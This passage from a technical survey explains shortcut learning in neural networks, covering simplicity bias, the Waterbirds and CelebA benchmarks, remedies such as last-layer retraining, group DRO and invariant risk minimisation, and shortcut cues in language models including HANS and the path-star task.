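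When Pezeshki and colleagues added a penalty on large outputs, test accuracy rose to 68.4%. The new network had still learned the colour, since it scored 9.4% on blank images with reversed colours, the same as the ordinary network. It did better on the digits because it had also learned their shapes. Ordinary training had made too little use of the available information about shape.

Their experiment on celebrity photographs avoids the problem with the labels, because the task is to classify hair colour, which is visible in the picture. Blond men made up only 0.85% of the training data. The ordinary network classified 94.6% of people correctly on average, but only 40.4% of the worst-classified group.

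Pezeshki and colleagues also discuss a thought experiment about a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position. A network can get zero loss by learning chess or by learning to read the arrows, and once it reads the arrows, learning chess can't lower the loss any further. They argue that learning the arrows would be harmless if the network learned chess as well.

A network may also stop encoding what it doesn't need. Adnan, Ioannou and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring Shortcut Learning using Mutual Information*, put a white patch on every even digit and trained networks to tell odd from even. The information the representation carried about the image rose and then fell sharply, and the loss on clean test images began to rise at the same point. With patches on only some of the even digits, the fall was much smaller. These measurements are upper bounds for idealised,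 infinitely wide networks, so they are only suggestive evidence about real ones.

Starvation reduces the total gradient for the intended feature, but it also increases the share that comes from the exceptions. In the two-weight model, the exceptions provide 5% of the gradient for shape at the first step, 14% at the second, and half when the weight on the background stops growing. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) argues that this shift can help a model learn the intended rule. Once the shortcut has saturated, the examples that agree with it contribute little, so the exceptions may have enough relative influence to overcome simplicity bias in a capable model. An imbalance that speeds up learning of the shortcut could therefore sometimes help.

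### Why exceptions often fail to correct the rule

In the two-weight model, the exceptions eventually determine what the model learns. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, started from this observation and asked why shortcuts persist even when the intended feature is linear and perfectly predictive. They found two reasons, which they call statistical and geometric skews.

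A statistical skew is a difference in how often each combination of features occurs. Early in training, when all examples have similar losses, the frequent combinations determine the direction of the weights. Later gradients are too small to undo this quickly. Nagarajan and colleagues solved a version of the two-weight problem in which both features have size 1, the shortcut agrees with the label with probability $p$, and the loss is $e^{-m}$. After training for time $t$,

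$$w_1 + w_2 = \ln(1+2pt), \qquad w_1 - w_2 = \ln\big(1+2(1-p)t\big).$$

For $p = 0.95$, the weight on the shortcut levels off at about 1.47, while the weight on the intended feature grows only logarithmically. The ratio of the shortcut's weight to the intended feature's is 0.24 at $t = 1{,}000$ and still 0.11 at $t = 1{,}000{,}000$.

To isolate this effect in real networks, researchers made two copies of each image in a set, one whose spurious feature matched the label and one whose spurious feature didn't. They then duplicated the matching copies until these outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplicates add no information and leave the max-margin solution unchanged, yet networks trained on the duplicated set were more vulnerable to changes in the spurious feature.

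A geometric skew affects the max-margin solution itself. Nagarajan and colleagues observed on two image datasets that the more examples a model has to fit, the larger its weights must be. Classifying everything by the intended features therefore takes large weights. It's cheaper to put some weight on the shortcut, which deals with the majority, and then fit only the few exceptions with the intended features. Let $\|w_{\text{all}}\|$ and $\|w_{\text{min}}\|$ be the lengths of the smallest intended-feature weights that fit all the examples and only the exceptions. For a shortcut of size 1, the max-margin weight on it satisfies, roughly,

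$$w_{\text{shortcut}} \;\geq\; 1 - 2\sqrt{\|w_{\text{min}}\| / \|w_{\text{all}}\|}.$$

When there are very few exceptions, the bound approaches 1. Flipping the shortcut then lowers an example's margin by 2, enough to turn a margin of 1 into $-1$.

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) show in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* that the model can also use pure noise to fit the exceptions. Their data resemble the two-weight example, with a shortcut of size 10 that agrees with the label 90% of the time, but they add 298 random numbers to each input. A linear model trained on 1,000 examples reached 100% training accuracy and a loss of around $10^{-9}$. On data where the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time, its accuracy stayed below 40%, even after 50,000 passes through the training data.

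The noise corresponds to the specks of dust. If the model sets its noise weights to the sum of the exceptions' noise vectors, each multiplied by its label, the margin of every exception rises by an amount proportional to the number of dimensions, $d$. The margins of the other examples change by random amounts that grow only as $\sqrt{d}$. With enough dimensions, the model can therefore classify the exceptions correctly with relatively little effect on the other examples. Puli and colleagues prove that if the exceptions are few enough, and the shortcut and the number of dimensions are large enough, the max-margin solution depends more on the shortcut than on the perfect intended feature. Requiring equal margins on all examples would rule out this solution, because in their setting only the intended feature can produce equal margins.

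People often blame such memorisation on overparameterisation, which means having more capacity than the model needs to fit the training set perfectly. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020), Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues varied the size of networks that classify hair colour. They weighted the loss so that each combination of hair colour and gender counted equally. The narrowest network had an error of 25.6% on its worst group. The widest ones fitted every training example and had worst-group errors above 60%, although their average error was lower. With logistic regression on Waterbirds, the lowest worst-group error was 26.6% for a small model and 42.4% for models large enough to fit every training example.

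Without the reweighting, both small and large models did badly on the worst group, so spare capacity was not the original cause of the shortcut. A small model that can't memorise the heavily weighted exceptions has to find a rule that covers them, but a large model can memorise them instead. In simulations where all the groups were the same size, extra capacity improved performance on the worst group.

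Puli and colleagues' model had 300 weights for 1,000 examples, so it was not overparameterised, but it had only about 100 exceptions to memorise. Whether a model learns the shortcut seems to depend on its capacity relative to the number of exceptions. This would also explain why the two-weight model, which has no spare weights, learns the intended rule.

### Where the explanations disagree

All of these accounts imply that a network can learn a shortcut and miss the intended feature, even when that feature is perfectly predictive and well within the network's ability to learn. They differ on what would change the outcome.

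If a statistical skew causes a model's reliance on a shortcut, longer training should slowly reduce it, but if the max-margin solution itself uses the shortcut (a geometric skew), longer training only brings the model closer to that solution. Deleting duplicates of ordinary examples reduces a statistical skew but not a geometric one, whereas adding new and varied exceptions should reduce both. Nagarajan and colleagues conclude that there is no single mechanism, even in the simplest tasks, which fits the evidence better than one explanation for every case.

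Researchers disagree more sharply about margins. Puli and colleagues attribute shortcuts to a preference for large margins, while Shah and colleagues see the problem as networks learning boundaries with small ones. In Shah's datasets, a boundary that used all the features would lie much further from the examples, so small changes to the input would be less likely to push an example across it.

Part of the conflict comes from measuring margins in different places. Pezeshki and colleagues point out that a network can have a large margin in its hidden representation and a small one in the input. The first max-margin proofs covered linear models. According to *Position* (2026), others have extended them to deep networks in which scaling all the weights scales the output by a fixed power, and experiments on image data found that margins keep growing after the training error reaches zero. These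 results don't imply that the network's decision boundary is far from the training images in input space.

Recent theory adds detail on when the switch from shortcut to intended rule should happen. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) studies a linear model almost identical to the two-weight example. The condition for simplicity bias is $\beta_s(2\alpha - 1) > \beta_c$, where $\beta_s$ is the strength of the shortcut, $\alpha$ is the probability that the shortcut matches the label, and $\beta_c$ is the strength of the intended feature. In the two-weight example, the left side is $5 \times 0.9 = 4.5$ and the right side is 1, which is also the ratio of the first gradients, 2.25 and 0.5.

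In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar (2026) use compression to explain how the amount of data affects which rule is learned. They treat learning as minimising the combined length of two descriptions, one of the rule and one of the labels given the rule. A simple shortcut has a short description, but every exception lengthens the description of the labels. If the shortcut is right 95% of the time, the exceptions add about 0.29 bits per example. If the intended rule takes 1,000 more bits to describe, it therefore gives the shorter total after about 3,500 examples.

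On this account, more data helps when it rules out a simple shortcut. It can also hurt if the extra examples make a complex cue worth learning when that cue is unreliable elsewhere. Kasetty and colleagues found that networks followed the predicted sequence of features on a partly synthetic benchmark. Similarly, in the dust-speck example, if 5% of photographs are exceptions, a training set reaches 24 exceptions at 480 photographs, and beyond that point the intended rule is favoured. If the data contain no exceptions, neither calculation favours the intended rule, however large the training set.

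### The same preference helps networks generalise

The preference for simple rules can also help networks generalise. Large networks can fit even random labels perfectly, so for any real dataset there are countless ways to fit the training examples and fail on new ones. Something has to steer training away from these solutions, and many researchers think it is a bias towards simple functions. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) makes this precise for logistic regression, where training converges to the max-margin direction and standard theorems guarantee that classifiers with large margins do well on new data from the same distribution.

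Pezeshki and colleagues suggest that gradient starvation can help in the same way, because leaving weak features unlearned protects a network from overfitting as long as the strong features stay predictive. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that, for a class of regression models, there is a trade-off between reliance on a spurious feature and test loss, so some reliance can improve performance on the training distribution.

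This defence doesn't cover every case. On Shah and colleagues' noisy dataset, simplicity bias lowered the networks' accuracy on an ordinary test by five points. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) finds that the bias can also make a model serve some groups worse than others because those groups are harder to model, even when the data are balanced and contain no obvious shortcut.

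Still, without any preference, a learner would have no basis for favouring a general rule over a lookup table. And the simplest solution isn't always a shortcut. In the chess book with red arrows, reading the arrows is the simplest way to predict the best move. Without the arrows, a network would have to memorise thousands of positions or find regularities across them, and a rule that keeps track of the pieces might be simpler than a memorised list.

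## Learning a feature and relying on it

A network that classifies a waterbird on land as a landbird may have no representation of the bird's body, or it may represent the body but give the background more weight. Both produce the same wrong answer. This leaves three separate claims to check: that the network encodes the intended feature, that its output depends on that feature, and that the feature still determines the output when the shortcut favors a different answer.

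A network can learn a feature without relying on it. Suppose, for example, that the last layer of a network receives two numbers, $b$ for the bird's body and $g$ for the background. Each is $+1$ if that part of the image indicates a waterbird, $-1$ if it indicates a landbird, and 0 if it is missing. The network classifies the image as "waterbird" when the score $w_b b + w_g g$ is positive.

| Weights $(w_b, w_g)$ | Waterbird on water | Waterbird on plain grey | Waterbird on land | Claims that hold |
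|--|--|--|--|--|
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | −1 | body encoded |
| (1, 2) | 3 | 1 | −1 | body encoded, output depends on it |
| (2, 1) | 3 | 2 | 1 | all three |

The representation is identical in every row, and a probe would recover $b$ perfectly each time. Only the weights of the last layer differ.

### What remains of the harder feature

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, used images whose features they controlled to study encoding. Each image showed one of ten shapes, in one of ten colours and one of ten textures. They trained networks to classify the images, then trained linear probes to read each feature from the upper layers. For comparison, they ran the same probes on networks with random weights.

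Untrained networks already encode a good deal about their inputs. In AlexNet, an older image classifier, probes could decode colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer before any training, and shape and texture better than chance. When colour and shape both predicted the label perfectly, colour remained almost perfectly decodable after training, but shape became harder to decode than in the untrained network in two of the three layers tested. Training had removed some information about shape, even though the network could have solved the task using shape alone.

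A second experiment used strings of 32 binary digits. A single linear layer could extract the easy feature from the first 16 digits, while the hard feature required a nonlinear combination of the other 16. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time. Even when the easy feature matched the label only 80% of the time, the network relied more on the easy one.

Probes could reliably read the hard feature only when the network was using it, and nonlinear probes did little better. Yet probes could recover an individual input digit with about 80% accuracy even when the feature it belonged to was useless for the task. The network had kept much of the information needed to compute the hard feature without computing the feature itself, so in this case the shortcut did coincide with a gap in the representation.

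### Waterbirds and worst-group accuracy

The standard test on photographs is Waterbirds, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto oceans and lakes or onto forests. In the training set, 95% of each kind of bird has the matching background:

| | Land background | Water background |
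|--|--|--|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

In the test set, half of each kind of bird is on each background. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest of the four groups' accuracies:

$$\min_{g}\; \Pr\big(f(x) = y \mid \text{group } g\big)$$

A classifier that looked only at the background would have a worst-group accuracy of 0%.

Sagawa and colleagues took a ResNet-50 that had already learned to classify ImageNet photographs and trained it on Waterbirds in the ordinary way. The resulting model classified every training image correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land. On test images, its average accuracy was 97.3% (weighting each group by its share of the training set), but its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%.

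### Retraining only the last layer

*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) examined what such a network learns about the birds. The researchers trained networks on versions of Waterbirds with different correlations between bird type and background, then tested them on mixed backgrounds and on the same birds against plain grey. The figures are worst-group accuracies.

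| Training images | Mixed backgrounds | Grey background |
|--|--|--|
| Background matches the bird 50% of the time | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches 95% of the time | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background always matches | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Grey backgrounds only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network trained without any birds on the wrong background did badly when bird and background conflicted. With the background removed, it identified birds about as well as the network trained on balanced data. So its output depended on the bird, but the background often outweighed it. Much as in the two-number example, the network's score for a full image was close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone.

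The network in the last row was trained only on grey backgrounds, so it can't have learned the correlation in Waterbirds, but it too scored just 75.2% on mixed backgrounds. Backgrounds can apparently interfere with recognition in other ways, so a low worst-group accuracy isn't enough to establish a shortcut.

If the problem lies in how the last layer weights the features, retraining only that layer should fix it. Kirichenko and colleagues call this method deep feature reweighting. They trained a network in the ordinary way, froze every layer except the last, and replaced the last with a new one fitted by logistic regression on held-out images. These images came in equal numbers from each group, so the background no longer predicted the label. For Waterbirds this took about 500 images.

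| Dataset | Task and shortcut | Worst group before | Worst group after | Average before | Average after |
|--|--|--|--|--|--|
| Waterbirds | kind of bird; background | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | blond hair in celebrity photographs; gender | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | whether one sentence contradicts or follows from another; negation words | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
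| CivilComments | toxic comments; mentions of identity groups | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

The averages fell because the shortcuts help on the training distribution. The layers that compute the representation hadn't changed, so the gains for the worst groups are strong evidence that the networks had already encoded the intended features.

The networks' behaviour was also a poor guide to the quality of their representations. Across eight training set-ups on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy ranged from 24.1% to 76.5% for the original networks, but only from 88.0% to 93.1% after last-layer retraining.

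### How far the result extends

The networks in that table were all pre-trained on large general datasets, which matters a great deal for Waterbirds. Kirichenko and colleagues took a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet, fitted a new last layer to its features without training the rest of the network on Waterbirds, and reached 88.7% worst-group accuracy. When they trained a network on Waterbirds from random weights, worst-group accuracy was 6.9% before they retrained the last layer and 53.9% after. Most of the useful bird features therefore came from pre-training, and the 4,795 Waterbirds training images were too few to make up for its absence.

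On CelebA, which has about 163,000 training images, the method worked without pre-training, raising worst-group accuracy from 39.8% to 85.0%. This is better evidence that a network can learn the intended feature while learning the shortcut. However, hair colour may be an unusually easy case, because colour can be decoded easily even from untrained networks.

Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks from random weights on images like those of Shah and colleagues, with a handwritten 0 or 1 above a second picture that determined the label. The second picture was another digit, a garment or a vehicle. When the top digit always matched the label in training, the networks had 0% accuracy on the worst group. A new last layer could still classify the lower picture accurately if it was a digit or a garment, which looks like evidence that the networks had learned its features.

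A control experiment weakens that conclusion. The researchers trained a network on the top digits alone, then fitted a new last layer on full images. This control scored 92.5% when the lower picture was a digit, 92.1% when it was a garment and 61.4% when it was a vehicle. The networks trained on full images did better for digits, at 99%, but about the same for garments and vehicles, so in those two cases there is no sign that they had learned anything specific to the lower picture. But when 1% or 5% of the training images broke the correlation, networks trained on full images beat the control for all three kinds of picture. Apparently, a few exceptions can be enough for a network to learn the intended feature, even if they don't change its answers.

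Differences in their setups largely reconcile the two sets of experiments. Hermann and Lampinen found that networks lost a feature most when an easier one made it redundant or when it was hard to compute. Kirichenko and colleagues found that features remained intact when the correlation had exceptions or the features were closer in difficulty.

Reweighting doesn't undo every bias. When an image combines the shape of one object with the texture of another, standard ImageNet networks usually classify it by texture. Fitting a new last layer to images with altered textures raised the share of shape-based answers from 21.4% to 34.0%, while training the whole network on those images raised it to 81.4%.

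### Remedies as tests of the cause

Changing one suspected cause of a failure can show whether it matters, and balancing the data is the most direct test. Kirichenko and colleagues balanced Waterbirds by changing only the backgrounds of some images, and worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% to 91.9%. The correlation between bird type and background must therefore have caused much of the failure.

It's often impossible to collect balanced data, so researchers change the training objective instead. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, replaces the average loss with the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

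$$\min_\theta \; \max_{g} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \hat P_g}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x), y)\big]$$

Here $\hat P_g$ is the set of training examples in group $g$. The algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues keeps a weight for each group, raises the weights of groups with high losses, and scales each gradient step by the weight of the example's group.

On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was initially 41.1% with both group DRO and ordinary training. The network could fit every training example, so even the worst group's training loss was close to zero, which left group DRO almost nothing to correct. Sagawa and colleagues then added a strong penalty on large weights, which kept the network from memorising the exceptions. With this penalty, worst-group accuracy was 86.7% for group DRO and 37.8% for ordinary training. These results support the previous section's explanation that networks keep the shortcut and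 memorise the exceptions.

In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) found that most of group DRO's benefit came from better weights in the last layer rather than better features. They retrained the last layers of networks trained with group DRO and of networks trained ordinarily. On Waterbirds, ordinary training scored 68.8% and group DRO 90.6% before this step, and 91.1% and 90.0% after it. Across six datasets, no method designed to protect the worst group beat ordinary training by more than one or two points once the last layers were retrained.

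The choice of network and pre-training affected the features much more. A larger network with broader pre-training scored 94% on Waterbirds when the researchers trained only a new last layer, and 94.3% when they first trained the whole network on the dataset. Its pre-training data included many of the same kinds of bird. Izmailov and colleagues therefore advise against using Waterbirds as a main measure of how well a method learns features.

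Detecting a collapsed lung in X-rays, where the shortcut is the chest tube, was an exception to the general pattern because retraining the last layer often brought little improvement. Izmailov and colleagues take this as a sign that the original weights were already about right.

### Looking for what stays the same

Group DRO requires someone to name the shortcut and label the training examples by it. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) proposed a method that needs only data from several sources, called environments. Suppose 80% of cows stand on grass in one country and 90% in another, with the same percentages of camels on sand and equal numbers of both animals. The probability that an animal on grass is a cow is then 0.8 in the first country and 0.9 in the second, so a classifier based on the animal's shape can be optimal in both countries, but one based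 on the background cannot.

The method looks for a representation $\Phi$ on which a single classifier $w$ is optimal in every training environment. If $R^e$ is the expected loss in environment $e$, the problem is

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w} \sum_{e} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \;\text{ for every } e.$$

Each constraint contains an optimisation problem of its own, so Arjovsky and colleagues use a penalty instead:

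$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_{e} \Big[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \,\big\| \nabla_{w \mid w=1.0}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \big\|^2 \Big]$$

The gradient measures whether multiplying the output by a slightly different number would lower the loss in that environment. If it would, the classifier isn't optimal there. The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of this term relative to accuracy.

"Invariant Risk Minimization" gives an example in which $x_1$ causes $y$, and $y$ causes $x_2$. $x_1$ and the noise in $y$ each have variance 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, while the noise in $x_2$ has variance 1 in both. Predicting $y$ from $x_1$ alone gives a coefficient of 1 in both environments. With both inputs, the best coefficients on $x_1$ and $x_2$ are about 0.09 and 0.91 in the first environment, and 0.05 and 0.95 in the second. Adding $x_2$ cuts the mean squared error in the first environment from 10 to about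 0.9, so ordinary training will rely on it. The resulting rule fails if something other than $y$ sets $x_2$.

Minimising the worst environment's loss doesn't help here, because it amounts to minimising a weighted average of the two environments' losses, and every such average favours $x_2$. Group DRO succeeds on Waterbirds because some of the groups consist entirely of birds on the wrong background. If Group DRO used the two countries as its groups, grass would still indicate "cow" at least 80% of the time in any mixture of them.

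Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, analyzed a model in which the label determines some features in the same way everywhere and others in a way that varies between environments. In the linear case, even with unlimited data from each environment, invariant risk minimization recovers the invariant rule only when there are more environments than dimensions of varying features. If scenery varied along 100 dimensions, the method would need at least 101 environments. With fewer, some predictors that use only the varying features have a lower training loss than the invariant rule.

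Their result for nonlinear networks is worse. A predictor can behave almost exactly like the invariant rule on the training environments, and so incur almost no extra penalty. Yet on environments that differ enough from those, it can behave like an ordinarily trained model, with accuracy close to zero if the correlations are reversed. The theorem proves only that such predictors exist, and training may not find them. Still, a low penalty doesn't guarantee that a network has stopped relying on the shortcut.

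### What each remedy has to know in advance

Kirichenko and colleagues compared the worst-group accuracy of several remedies in 2022:

| Method | Where it needs group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|--|--|--|--|
| Ordinary training | nowhere | 74.9% | 46.9% |
| Just Train Twice (finds likely exceptions, then gives them more weight) | held-out data, to choose settings | 86.7% | 81.1% |
| Training on a balanced subset | training and held-out data | 89.1% | 85.6% |
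| Group DRO | training and held-out data | 91.4% | 88.9% |
| Last-layer retraining | held-out data, to fit the layer and choose settings | 92.9% | 88.3% |

Every method that improved on ordinary training used some knowledge of the shortcut, even if only to choose the method's settings. Invariant risk minimisation doesn't require knowing what the shortcut is, but someone has to divide the data into environments where the shortcut's correlation with the label differs.

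Group DRO can work even when the groups are defined imprecisely. When Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender in CelebA with whether the person wore lipstick, and added four irrelevant attributes, it still reached 78.9% accuracy. Missing labels were more damaging in *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022). A model trained in the ordinary way classified 60% of the minority examples in Waterbirds correctly. Group DRO raised this to 83% with complete group labels, but did not improve on it when some were missing.

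### From wrong answers to missing knowledge

A network that relies on a shortcut may still represent the intended feature. The network that scored 38.4% on birds with conflicting backgrounds could identify almost all of the same birds on a grey background. To show that a feature is missing, researchers have to look for it inside the network. If they find it, they need a control, such as an untrained network or one trained on the shortcut alone, to show that the network learned it during training.

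The same caution applies to claims about world models. A network might track the position in a game and still choose its moves by a cruder rule, so bad moves alone wouldn't show that it had failed to track the position. But finding one feature doesn't show that a network has a coherent model either. The new last layers recovered a single property of each image, such as whether the bird was a waterbird or whether the hair was blond. A world model has to represent many facts about a situation at once, and researchers would have to test whether the network represents them consistently.

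## Shortcuts in language models

Words and sentence patterns can mislead a language model much as backgrounds mislead an image classifier. Researchers can control text more exactly than photographs, because swapping two nouns can reverse a sentence's meaning without changing its vocabulary.

### Word overlap and entailment

Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge". McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, pointed out that a model could get this example right by assuming that a premise entails any hypothesis made up of its own words. That assumption fails if the premise is "The actor was paid by the judge", which has the same words but means that the judge paid the actor.

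They expected models to learn this rule from MultiNLI, a standard training set, because 2,158 of its examples support the rule and only 261 contradict it. In 133 of those 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could keep the rule and handle these cases with a second rule about negation words, leaving 128 exceptions, about 5% of the examples to which the first rule applies.

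To find out which rule models had learned, McCoy and colleagues generated a test set called HANS from sentence templates. It covers word overlap and two narrower rules. One is that a premise entails any unbroken run of its words, so "The doctor near the actor danced" would entail "The actor danced". The other is that a premise entails any complete grammatical unit inside it, so "If the artist slept, the actor ran" would entail "The artist slept". HANS has 10,000 sentence pairs for each rule, and the rule gives the wrong answer for half of them.

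Four models trained on MultiNLI did well on its ordinary test. On HANS, they were nearly always right when the rules gave the right answer, but their accuracy was mostly below 10% when the rules gave the wrong one. BERT, the strongest of the four, got 39% on one kind of misleading word-overlap pair but 0% on pairs that swapped subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". A model that couldn't parse the grammar would be guessing and score around 50%, so a score near zero is good evidence that the model follows a rule.

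The models probably didn't all fail for the same reason. One receives no information about word order, so it can't represent who paid whom. BERT does receive this information, and McCoy and colleagues cite an experiment by Goldberg in which it was good at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires telling subjects from objects. McCoy and colleagues attribute the failure largely to the training data, and adding HANS-like examples to the training set reduced the errors. BERT therefore resembles the Waterbirds networks, which encoded the bird but gave too much weight to the background.

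### The same cues in the models of 2024

In *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) gave similar tests to eight chat models. Their Shortcut Suite uses the three rules from HANS and also changes MultiNLI examples in three ways that shouldn't affect the answer. They added a truism with a negation to the hypothesis ("and green is not red"), padded sentences with five repetitions of a phrase like "and red is red", or rewrote the premise in the style of the Bible.

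The table gives accuracy when the models answered directly, without worked examples. The HANS columns include only pairs for which the rule gives the wrong answer. Guessing would score 50% in those columns and about 33% in the others.

| Model | Unaltered MultiNLI | HANS: word overlap | HANS: run of words | HANS: grammatical unit | Negation added | Padding added | Bible style |
|--|--|--|--|--|--|--|--|
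| GPT-4 | 85.6% | 100.0% | 73.5% | 80.0% | 54.3% | 67.4% | 70.0% |
| Gemini-Pro | 76.2% | 97.7% | 48.6% | 47.2% | 53.1% | 56.2% | 62.5% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 56.7% | 83.8% | 58.3% | 40.2% | 39.8% | 43.3% | 51.5% |
| Llama 2 13B | 54.3% | 42.2% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 54.6% | 55.4% | 53.8% |

GPT-4 no longer followed the word-overlap rule at all, but adding a meaningless negation still lowered its score by 31 points. Negation words may not explain the whole drop, because padding without negation lowered its score by 18 points.

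Larger models weren't always more robust. When the prompt included three worked examples, Llama 2's score on the misleading grammatical-unit pairs fell from 33.1% with 7 billion parameters to 12.1% with 13 billion and 1.6% with 70 billion.

Yuan and colleagues also tried chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and concluded that it notably reduces reliance on shortcuts. Their figures support a weaker conclusion for some models. Llama 2 13B rose from 6.0% to 56.8% on the misleading run-of-words pairs but fell from 99.7% to 52.5% on the pairs where the rule was right, so its average barely changed, from 52.9% to 54.7%. The model had stopped favouring "entailment" but was hardly better at recognising when it was the right answer. GPT-4 did improve on grammatical units, from 80.0% to 94.0% on the misleading pairs with almost no loss on the others,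 but it got worse on misleading runs of words.

A model's written reasoning can also contain the shortcut. Given the premise "The manager near the professor recommended the bankers", Gemini-Pro accepted the hypothesis that the professor had recommended them. Its analysis described the premise and hypothesis as syntactically identical.

### Copying a path instead of planning it

The models discussed so far learned shortcuts from correlations in their data. Next-token training can create another kind of shortcut, because it shows the model part of the answer. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) designed a simple task to demonstrate this in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*.

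A path-star graph has a central point with several arms leading away from it. Suppose there are two arms, 12→40→7→88 and 12→31→65→9. The model receives the six links in random order, followed by the start, 12, and the goal, 88. It should answer "12, 40, 7, 88".

As in ordinary pre-training, the model predicts each number from the correct earlier numbers, even when it would have predicted different ones. Researchers call this teacher forcing.

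| Part of the answer the model sees | Correct next number | What the model needs to do |
|--|--|--|
| 12 | 40 | work out which arm leads to 88 |
| 12, 40 | 7 | find the link that starts at 40 |
| 12, 40, 7 | 88 | find the link that starts at 7 |

Only the first prediction requires planning. For each later one, the model can look up the preceding number in the list of links and copy the number it leads to, without considering the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues.

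The first step is easy to find by working backwards from the goal. The link that ends at 88 starts at 7, and the link that ends at 7 starts at 40, so the path must begin with 40. If the model couldn't see the earlier numbers, predicting the later ones would help it learn this method, since finding 7 takes one step back from the goal and finding 40 takes two. But once the model can copy the later numbers, predicting them no longer helps it learn to work backwards.

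The model can now learn the method only from predicting the first number, which it gets right only if every backward step is right. If a path required four steps and each had ten candidate operations, the model would have to find one combination among 10,000, with no partial credit for getting some of the steps right. Bachmann and Nagarajan prove that, under certain assumptions, the search grows exponentially with the number of steps.

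Two transformers (one of them the pre-trained GPT-2 Large) and Mamba, a recurrent network, learned to reproduce the training paths perfectly after training on 200,000 graphs. On new graphs of the same shape, they found the right path about as often as if they had picked an arm at random, which is about 20% of the time with five arms. They had presumably memorised the first steps of the training paths.

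To check that the models were copying, the researchers gave them a random neighbour of the start as the first step. Except on graphs with many arms, the models followed that neighbour's arm to its end almost 100% of the time, whether or not it led to the goal.

A conventional test could easily miss this failure. On a graph with five arms of four numbers each, a model that guesses the first number and copies the other three would get 80% of the numbers right if it were always given the correct earlier numbers, but it would find only 20% of the paths.

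Changing the training confirmed the explanation. Even models trained from scratch could solve the task when they had to give the path in reverse, starting from the goal. In another version, the researchers hid the earlier part of the answer behind placeholder tokens. The models then usually failed to fit even the training graphs, but on some easier graphs they learned the whole path, including the first step. They learned the later numbers first, as expected if they were working backwards. Models trained with next-latent prediction, a more recent method that also trains them to predict their own next internal state, solve the task too.

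The path-star failure doesn't quite fit the usual definition of a shortcut, because the models fail on new examples from the training distribution. The copying rule is also correct whenever the previous number is correct. It causes the failure by removing the training signal for planning, much as learning an easy feature reduces the training signal for a harder one.

The result shows a failure of learning, since a next-token predictor can in principle represent any distribution over sequences. This failure also differs from the common criticism that small errors accumulate. A model with a 1% chance of error per token has an 87% chance of at least one error in 200 tokens, but it may still have learned a good plan. In the path-star task, the models never learned to choose the first step.

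Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture that the same thing happens in richer tasks, such as writing a story whose backstory has to set up its ending, but this is hard to test. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) describes how the path-star task has since become part of a debate about whether next-token prediction has fundamental limits.

### When a cheaper computation is exact

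Computing something in fewer steps than the obvious method isn't always a fault. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, studied systems with a finite number of states, in which each input $\sigma_t$ changes the state by a fixed rule:

$$q_t = \delta(q_{t-1}, \sigma_t)$$

For example, the input 1 flips a light switch and the input 0 leaves it alone. The obvious way to find the final state is to apply the rule once per input, as a recurrent network can. A transformer passes the whole sequence through a fixed number of layers, usually far fewer than the number of inputs. Liu and colleagues therefore call a network a "shortcut" if it gives the right state after every input but its depth grows more slowly than the length of the sequence.

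One such method combines inputs in pairs. For example, the inputs 1, 0, 1, 1 mean flip, keep, flip, flip. Flip then keep gives flip, and flip then flip gives keep. Combining these two results gives flip, so the switch ends in the opposite position. This takes two rounds instead of four steps, and 100 inputs take seven rounds. The method works for any finite system, because each combination is also a mapping from states to states.

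Many systems have even shallower solutions, whose depth doesn't depend on the input's length. For the switch, a network can count the ones and check whether the total is odd. Liu and colleagues show that some other systems have no solution of constant depth and reasonable width unless the complexity classes $\mathsf{TC}^0$ and $\mathsf{NC}^1$ are equal.

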